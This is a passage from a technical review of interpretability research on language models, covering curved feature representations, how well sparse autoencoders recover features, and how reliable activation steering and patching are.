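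When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 percent of its variation in six dimensions. A linear probe could still read the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the count is represented by a single direction, because a linear probe can also succeed on a curve that advances steadily in some direction as it twists.

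Ten latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder cover the curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the character count grows. Usually two latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main dimensions at an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count in the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another number. Editing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

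To decide whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the preceding line break. An attention head makes this comparison. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends most to tokens whose keys have a large dot product with the query. If the count and the width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A count of 20 on a 120-character line would then give 2,400, more than the 2,250 for a count of 45 on a 50-character line, although only the second line is nearly full.

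If the count and the width each lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at an offset. Suppose both curves are circles, with one step per character. If the head turns the count forward by five steps, the dot product is largest when the count is five below the width, whatever the width is. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head multiplied them by its query and key weights, the similarity was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

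One head is not precise enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum distinguishes the whole range. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that do not. On real text, that boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

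Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to program code. As the researchers had predicted from the account, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line caused these heads to attend to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

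Work on other models suggests that such neat curves are not universal. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared several open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 for bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, and messier representations when the quantity depended on several positions or on meaning. The original case does not fit this pattern well, because a character count adds up lengths across a whole line.

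### Why representations curve

Gurnee and colleagues explain the character curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. Putting them all on one ray would require either tiny gaps between neighbours or very long vectors for the high counts. Long vectors don't help because transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors, which removes differences in length. A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and still separates neighbouring counts.

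This compromise produces ripples in how similar the vectors are. Vectors for close counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. These ripples are a form of interference, spread along a curve. The researchers got the same ripples from a simulation without language. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let the points settle.

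Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a more general theory of how distance in activation space relates to distance between concepts. They propose that cosine similarity encodes a feature's own geometry through the shortest paths along the manifold. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance from January is 1.41 to April and 2 to July, although July is twice as many months away. The distances along the circle are 1.57 and 3.14, so July is also twice as far by this measure. The cosine similarity of close neighbours determines the length of each small step along the path, and the path's length is the sum of these steps. Modell and colleagues found support for the theory's main assumptions and predictions in text embeddings and language model activations.

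The theory connects the shape of a representation to how closely the concepts are related. A network likely learns these relationships from word statistics, as the small autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text did for its circle of months.

### Onion representations

The least linear known case comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to memorise up to nine tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden vector.

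One would expect a different set of directions for each position in the sequence. The smallest networks instead use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs, and mark its position by the length of the vector. With made-up scales, the sequence "c, a, b" might become

hidden vector = 1 × c + 0.1 × a + 0.01 × b

The largest part determines the first output, "c". The network receives "c" as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves "a" as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

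They tested three descriptions of the hidden vector by using each to replace a token in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence:

| Size of hidden vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

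In the two smallest networks, only the onion description works. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions, while the onion needs only 30. Even nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence from the hidden vector at once. Successful probes had to remove the tokens one by one.

In the largest network, edits based on any of the three descriptions succeed, so a successful onion edit does not show that a network relies on an onion representation. The onion representation also suits only tasks that read a sequence in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something similar could occur in transformers, but they did not test any.

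### What does "linear" mean here?

Whether these cases refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on how one interprets it. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, a co-author of the original toy-model paper, acknowledged that the paper's definition had combined two claims. One is that each feature has a single dimension, and the other, which Olah considers much more important, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. That is, a network represents several features together by adding their vectors, and represents a stronger feature by making its vector longer.

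A circle can satisfy both of these conditions. Each day is a ray from zero, a longer vector along the Tuesday ray means "Tuesday" more strongly, and the network can add that vector to the vectors for other features. The GPT-2 circles fit this description because their points varied most along a direction that tracked intensity, which made the full shape closer to a cone. A probe for Tuesday alone would still find a direction. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a small linear subspace, and say they dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

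One can also defend the one-dimensional claim by choosing different features. The circle's horizontal and vertical coordinates each have their own direction, so one could call them two features. Engels and colleagues' definition rules this out because the two coordinates depend on each other, but someone who rejects the definition can still hold the one-dimensional claim. One could also treat the days of the week as seven correlated features. The months in the Wikipedia autoencoder were twelve separate features by design and still formed a circle, so a circle alone is not enough to tell whether there is one feature or several.

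The interventions on Mistral do not settle this either, because a model that had seven directions and answered according to the one with the largest projection would also give answers that depend on the angle. Olah suggested looking for intermediate values, such as "midnight on Tuesday" lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found this continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. A continuous quantity explains this naturally, but a mixture of two neighbouring day features would also lie in between.

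The onion fails Olah's second condition. Making a token's vector longer does not make the token more strongly present but moves it to an earlier position. The hidden vector is still a sum, but no fixed linear readout can recover all its parts. The cases therefore bear on different versions of the hypothesis:

| Case | Networks | Against "one feature, one direction"? | Against linearity in Olah's sense? |
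|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for days and months | GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Yes, if the cycle is one feature | No |
| Helix for numbers | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, if the number is one feature | No |
| Curve for character count | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, if the count is one feature | No |
| Onion for token sequences | Small recurrent networks | Yes | Yes |

Lee and colleagues count the circles, the helix and the onion as counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. For large language models, the evidence so far is against the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not against the claim that they add and scale.

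### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

Each latent of a sparse autoencoder has one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways the latents might represent a curve. In capture, the same few latents are active at every point on the curve, and their changing strengths trace its shape. In shattering, each latent is active on only its own stretch of the curve, so there might be one latent for each day. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping latents and no small group that accounts for the whole curve.

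The researchers tested five types of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The layer contained curves for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours, and moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. They rebuilt each curve from a growing number of latents. Accuracy kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the curve occupied, which is the sign of dilution. On the curve for years, some latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a decade.

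An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a curve accurately even though no single latent shows that the curve exists. Someone who read only the texts that activate one latent might label it "years ending in 7" and miss the timeline. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that steering with one latent often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

Their results may also explain why the search in GPT-2 found so few multi-dimensional features. That search grouped latents with similar directions, but latents for different parts of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped latents that are active together unusually often or rarely, since latents for separate stretches of a curve are not active at the same time. This recovered the known curves for temperature and colour and found a new one for how uncertain or imprecise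 a scientific measurement is. The grouping is unreliable when latents respond to several things at once, and the comparison between methods used only three curves with three latents each.

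## Is there one correct list of a network's features?

Probes find only properties that someone has thought to look for. To explain a whole network, researchers would need a list of all its features, and sparse autoencoders have been their main tool for producing one. If a layer's activations are sums of feature directions, there may be a single correct list, in which case every well-trained autoencoder should find it. Researchers have tested this by varying the autoencoder's size, training objective and random starting weights.

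### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activation vector h into a longer list z of latent activations, then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(Eh + e)

rebuilt vector = Dz + c

Row i of E determines when latent i is active. Column i of D, written Dᵢ, is the direction that latent i adds to the rebuilt vector, and together these directions form the dictionary. The vectors e and c are constant offsets.

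Training minimises the average of

|h − rebuilt vector|² + λ × sum over all latents i of zᵢ × |Dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which keeps most latents at zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every zᵢ and double every Dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

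If networks represent features as directions in superposition, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. The autoencoder fits vectors in this same form. The hypothesis would therefore gain support if a few latents could rebuild each vector, people could understand what each latent responds to, and changing a latent had the expected effect on the output.

Activations have some of the structure that this requires. Gao and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues review, trained autoencoders on activations from GPT-2 small and on random, normally distributed vectors. According to their fitted exponents, making the dictionary ten times larger reduces the error by about 45 percent for GPT-2 but only 9 percent for the random vectors, excluding the constant part of the error.

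### Twelve million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found latents for properties such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live latents.

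One of these responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

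Another latent is active on errors in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set it high on correct code, the model produced a false error message. With the latent set to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error.

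These tests show that a latent's strong activations match its description and that changing the latent affects the model's output in a way that fits the description. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether a latent is active every time its concept appears. The dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them.

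Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance that it did passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have a 50 percent chance of getting its own latent in a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine concepts

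In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a correct list of features would have to be unique and complete, and that its entries would have to be atomic, meaning that they could not be divided further.

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the entries. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle-sized dictionary had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. Bricken and colleagues also found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

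Splitting may be harmless if larger dictionaries describe the data in finer detail, but it can also happen when there is no finer detail to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, considered data consisting of two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

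Leask and colleagues tested whether smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 were complete by adding latents from larger ones. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated directions already there. Others improved it because they captured information the smaller dictionaries had missed entirely. One of these, for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary.

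Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six latents needs two active latents to represent a blue square, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, which has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The larger dictionary has a lower loss even though "blue" and "square" are the more basic features.

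Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

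This suggests that the latents are not atomic, but it does not show that the network itself uses the parts as units. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-2 uses the parts separately. A network might well have a single feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those for Germany and science, just as the month directions in the Wikipedia autoencoder were close to related words.

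### How a latent can miss its own concept

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a less visible problem that arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child.

Suppose the parent has direction w₁ and the child has direction w₂. The directions have length one and are at right angles, and both features have the value 1 when active. The parent occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with the child with probability 0.2. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. In an absorbing dictionary, the first latent has direction w₁ but is inactive on "short", while the second has direction w₁ + w₂ and represents both features at once:

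| Active features | Probability | Activation vector | Faithful latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Parent only | 0.3 | w₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Parent and child | 0.2 | w₁ + w₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three vectors exactly. If the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations, the faithful dictionary has an average penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, and the absorbing one has 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. Weighting each activation by the length of its direction raises the absorbing dictionary's penalty only to 0.58.

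Training can also reach the absorbing dictionary gradually. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, the reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 × (2 − δ), which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1.

Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect words that start with S but is inactive on "short". A second latent, for variants of the word "short", is active instead. The second latent's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but the second latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

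The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set each latent to zero in turn. Only the "short" latent had a large effect on the score of the right answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before setting it to zero, the effect was no longer significant. The model's information about the first letter had therefore passed through a latent that seemed to be about something else.

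"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, although only for the first letters of words. Anyone who used a latent affected by absorption to detect a concept would get false negatives, which would never appear among the latent's top examples.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem. When an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. Changing the dictionary size therefore replaces one kind of distortion with another.

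### The same data, different latents

Two autoencoders can find different latents even if they differ only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. Researchers usually match latents from two runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. The share that reappears varies greatly between studies:

| Study | Where | Number of latents | Share that reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 3,072 | 94% |
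| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | About 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP layer | About 131,000 | 30% |

The share falls as the dictionaries grow, but the studies also used different models, types of autoencoder and matching rules. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

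Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what distinguishes the latents that reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer and counted how often each latent from one run had a match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

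Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents to make up for their being active less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, while stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and meanings.

Individual unstable latents did not recur across seeds, but the space they spanned largely did. Different seeds might give different latents for the same space because many sets of directions can describe it equally well, just as you can draw the axes of a plane at any angle. This would be expected for curved features, which autoencoders cover with many latents. But the space was so large that we can learn little from its recurrence about which properties it represents. The unstable latents effectively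 used about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones.

### Tests with known answers

The surest way to test an autoencoder is to give it data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and sparsity, and counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

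When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, nearly all for the most common features, while the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent. Another type, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 directions but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

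This is a demanding test because the data had only 100 dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula for sparse optimisation, k ln(n/k), gives a width of about 102 before any constants. Real layers may be less crowded. On the other hand, the synthetic features were independent, so the test left out the parent and child features that cause absorption.

Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether the usual scores for dictionaries depend on what the autoencoder has learned. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In one version, the latent directions never changed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, the rows that determine when each latent is active stayed random.

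One score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description, which texts activate a latent. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. For one type of autoencoder, the other scores were:

| Score | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Activation pattern fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
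| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The version with nearly fixed directions comes closest overall, but its directions are not entirely random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, that leaves considerable room to learn. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to at most 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. The results show that high scores do not guarantee a good dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

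Some scores may not measure the right thing. Shi and colleagues review an audit in which Chanin (2026) used synthetic data to test a score for how well a dictionary isolates concepts. A perfect dictionary, made of the true directions with exactly the right activations, ranked below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

Board games provide known answers in a trained network. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues report, trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. They measured how well single latents identify properties of the board (coverage), and how well one can reconstruct the board by combining all the latents that are reliable when active:

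| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best autoencoders | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoders on an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The large gap between the last two rows shows that the autoencoders found information that the transformer had learned. They found less of it than the probes did, but the probes had labelled examples. Reconstruction scored higher than coverage, as one would expect from splitting, where several latents each detect a property in some positions but none detects it in all of them.

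### What the dictionary leaves out

The difference between the original activation vector and the rebuilt one is called the residual, or sometimes "dark matter". For Claude 3 Sonnet, it contained up to 35 percent of the variance. Larger dictionaries reduce it, but perhaps not to zero. In a later paper than the one on circular features, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance in a layer of Gemma 2 9B as

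0.186 + 2.708 / m^0.317

where m is the number of latents. By this formula, going from about 16,000 latents to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31 to 22 percent, and no dictionary would bring it below 18.6 percent. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested.

Part of the residual comes from the training objective. Suppose a single feature has the value 1 and the autoencoder has found its exact direction, as a unit vector. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too small even though the direction is correct. Rare features without a latent of their own also add to the residual. So do properties present on nearly every token, because representing them would incur the penalty almost all the time.

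The residual has structure. Engels and colleagues predicted its size at each token from the original activation with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, and contexts that were hard for small dictionaries remained hard for large ones. The residual can also matter for behaviour. Marks and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that deleting it from a small Pythia model's residual stream severely disrupted the model.

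### Better objectives and causal tests

Many of these faults come from the loss function, so researchers have tried changing it. TopK removes the penalty that shrinks activations. Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, address absorption by requiring each of several nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on its own. If the smallest part has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to be active on "short" too.

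This reduced absorption on the first-letter task but lowered explained variance by about two percentage points. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries in which Matryoshka was the only type whose absorption did not worsen as the dictionaries grew. But it did no better than other types on board games, and it was one of the three that found only 7 to 9 percent of the synthetic directions.

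*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains the autoencoder to keep the model's output the same when the model runs on the rebuilt activations. An ordinary autoencoder devoted 593 latents to a group around one direction with high variance, although that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. A version that also had to preserve the activations of later layers devoted only two. However, Shi and colleagues report that training on the output alone gave different latents with different seeds.

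Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs with different seeds. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This method makes the list more reproducible, but it would also keep errors that occur in every run, such as absorption.

Causal tests can separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which GPT-2 has to predict who receives something, such as "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to". They tested whether editing a few latents could change the answer as much as copying in activations from a different sentence. Autoencoders with random, fixed directions did much worse than trained ones. The trained ones were also flawed, spreading the order of the two names, which has only two possible values, over at least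 ten latents.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found similarly mixed results when steering an astronomy model with directions from 15 dictionaries. Directions from all 15 had more of the intended effect than a random direction of the same length, but those from 13 did worse than the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so a causal finding about one dictionary may not hold for another.

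### When is the answer unique?

Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if the data can come from only one set of directions, apart from their order and scale. In a layer with two dimensions and two features, the activation vectors form a round cloud if both features are always active and their values are normally distributed with equal variance. Any pair of perpendicular axes describes that cloud equally well. If each feature is rarely active, most of the nonzero vectors lie on two lines, one along each feature's direction, so sparsity can make the dictionary identifiable.

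In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with results about training. Under certain conditions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying variables of the data up to a linear mixing. Compressed sensing then provides guarantees for undoing the mixing with a sparse code. Finally, they propose behavioural tests of whether people can interpret the resulting code.

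Real autoencoders may not meet such conditions. Cui and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Shi and colleagues review, found that the best solution of the usual objective recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. Parent and child features add another difficulty because different lists of features can fit the same activations. In the absorption example, the only activation vectors are 0, w₁ and w₁ + w₂. The features "starts with S" and "short" describe them perfectly, but so do "starts with S but is not *short*" and "short, including its first letter". More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the two lists.

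How the rest of the network uses the activations can decide between the lists. When Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of "short", it depends on the same direction that marks other words starting with S, which supports the first list. If a feature is a variable that the network uses, a method that examines only one layer's activations may lack the information needed to find the correct list.

### Why a failed dictionary does not refute superposition

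Superposition is a claim about how a network assigns features to directions, while a dictionary is a researcher's estimate of those directions. The estimate can fail whether or not the claim is true. Absorption occurs in the example above even though the two features are at right angles, so it doesn't require superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data with superposition, placing 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and most autoencoders still missed most of the directions. Since autoencoders fail even when features are in superposition, their failure on a language model is not evidence against superposition.

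The 12 million live latents of the autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet do not prove superposition, because the autoencoder could have produced them by splitting and combining far fewer features.

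## Does the network use the directions that researchers find?

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a layer's activations without showing which directions the rest of the network uses, and a linear probe has the same limitation. Suppose French text raises two numbers in a layer's activation vector by 1 each, but later layers give the first number zero weight. A probe can detect French equally well from either number, so it can't show which one the network uses. An intervention can, because only changing the second number affects the output.

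Training puts little pressure on the network to remove an unused number like this, since the number doesn't affect the loss. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let h be an activation vector and v a direction of length one. Ablating the direction gives

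h − (h · v) v

and steering along it with strength α gives

h + α v

Ablation tests whether the network depends on a direction, and steering tests whether adding the direction to the activations changes the output. Both tests can mislead. Ablating a direction that the network uses may have no effect because another component carries the same information. Strong steering can create activations that never occur on real text, so the output may reveal little about how the network normally works.

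Patching takes the new value from a real input instead. The general form, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it, replaces the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. To copy a single direction from text A into text B, researchers compute

patched vector = h_B + (h_A · v − h_B · v) v

The French direction in the earlier example is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Text A has the activation vector (2, 1, 2) and a projection of 2.8, while text B has (2, 3, −1) and a projection of 0.4. The patch adds 2.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) to text B's vector, which gives (3.44, 3, 0.92). Its projection is now 2.8, the same as text A's. If later layers use this direction to determine the output language, French words should become more likely after text B.

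### When does steering work?

Steering often works on average but fails on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Joschka Braun, 2025) tested it in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a certain behaviour or personality trait. The steering vector for each set was the average difference between the model's activations for the two answers, taken over 250 questions. For about a third of the test questions, adding this vector made the answer that showed the behaviour or trait less likely instead of more likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the sets.

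Steering worked better when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. If two questions give the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each of them. If the differences are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), they mostly cancel out, and their average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each. In Braun's most steerable sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average of the differences, while in the least steerable sets it was more than four times as long.

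Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers lay far apart along the steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. In the sets where steering worked badly, the groups overlapped along this vector, but a linear classifier could still separate them along another direction. This is only weak evidence that the property is readable but hard to steer, because Braun fitted the classifier and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activation vectors. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate that many points, whatever their labels.

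Changing the prompts used to build the steering vectors did not solve the problem. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities to each other ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average, and mostly on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours. Since such different vectors work about equally well, it is also hard to call any one of them the model's own direction for a behaviour.

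Steering also works better when a layer's activations are closer to the format of the output. The logit lens applies the map that a model normally uses after its last layer to an earlier layer, which shows the word the model would predict if it stopped there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how often this prediction was right for 24 concepts with two possible answers each. The logit lens's accuracy at its best layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 0.77, while for concepts such as odd and even numbers the change was typically below 0.01.

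A model may contain the relevant information at layers well before those where this kind of steering works. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a nonlinear probe on Gemma 2 2B recovered the next item with 91 percent accuracy at layer 5, while the logit lens's accuracy was zero until layer 18. Steering had almost no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Billa takes the gap as a sign that the model represents the answer nonlinearly at first. The probe may also have computed the next item itself from the earlier ones in the prompt. The tasks all concerned the next word, so the results may not extend to behaviours that unfold over a whole response. Billa notes that steering with a refusal direction worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

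### Latents, averages and prompts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other ways of controlling a model. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and had the models respond to ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero.

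Prompting worked best for steering, followed by finetuning (further training of the model's weights). Autoencoder latents did worse than the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. This difference was also among the best methods for detecting a concept, and the latents were again not competitive. The concepts came from existing descriptions of the latents, which should have favoured the latents.

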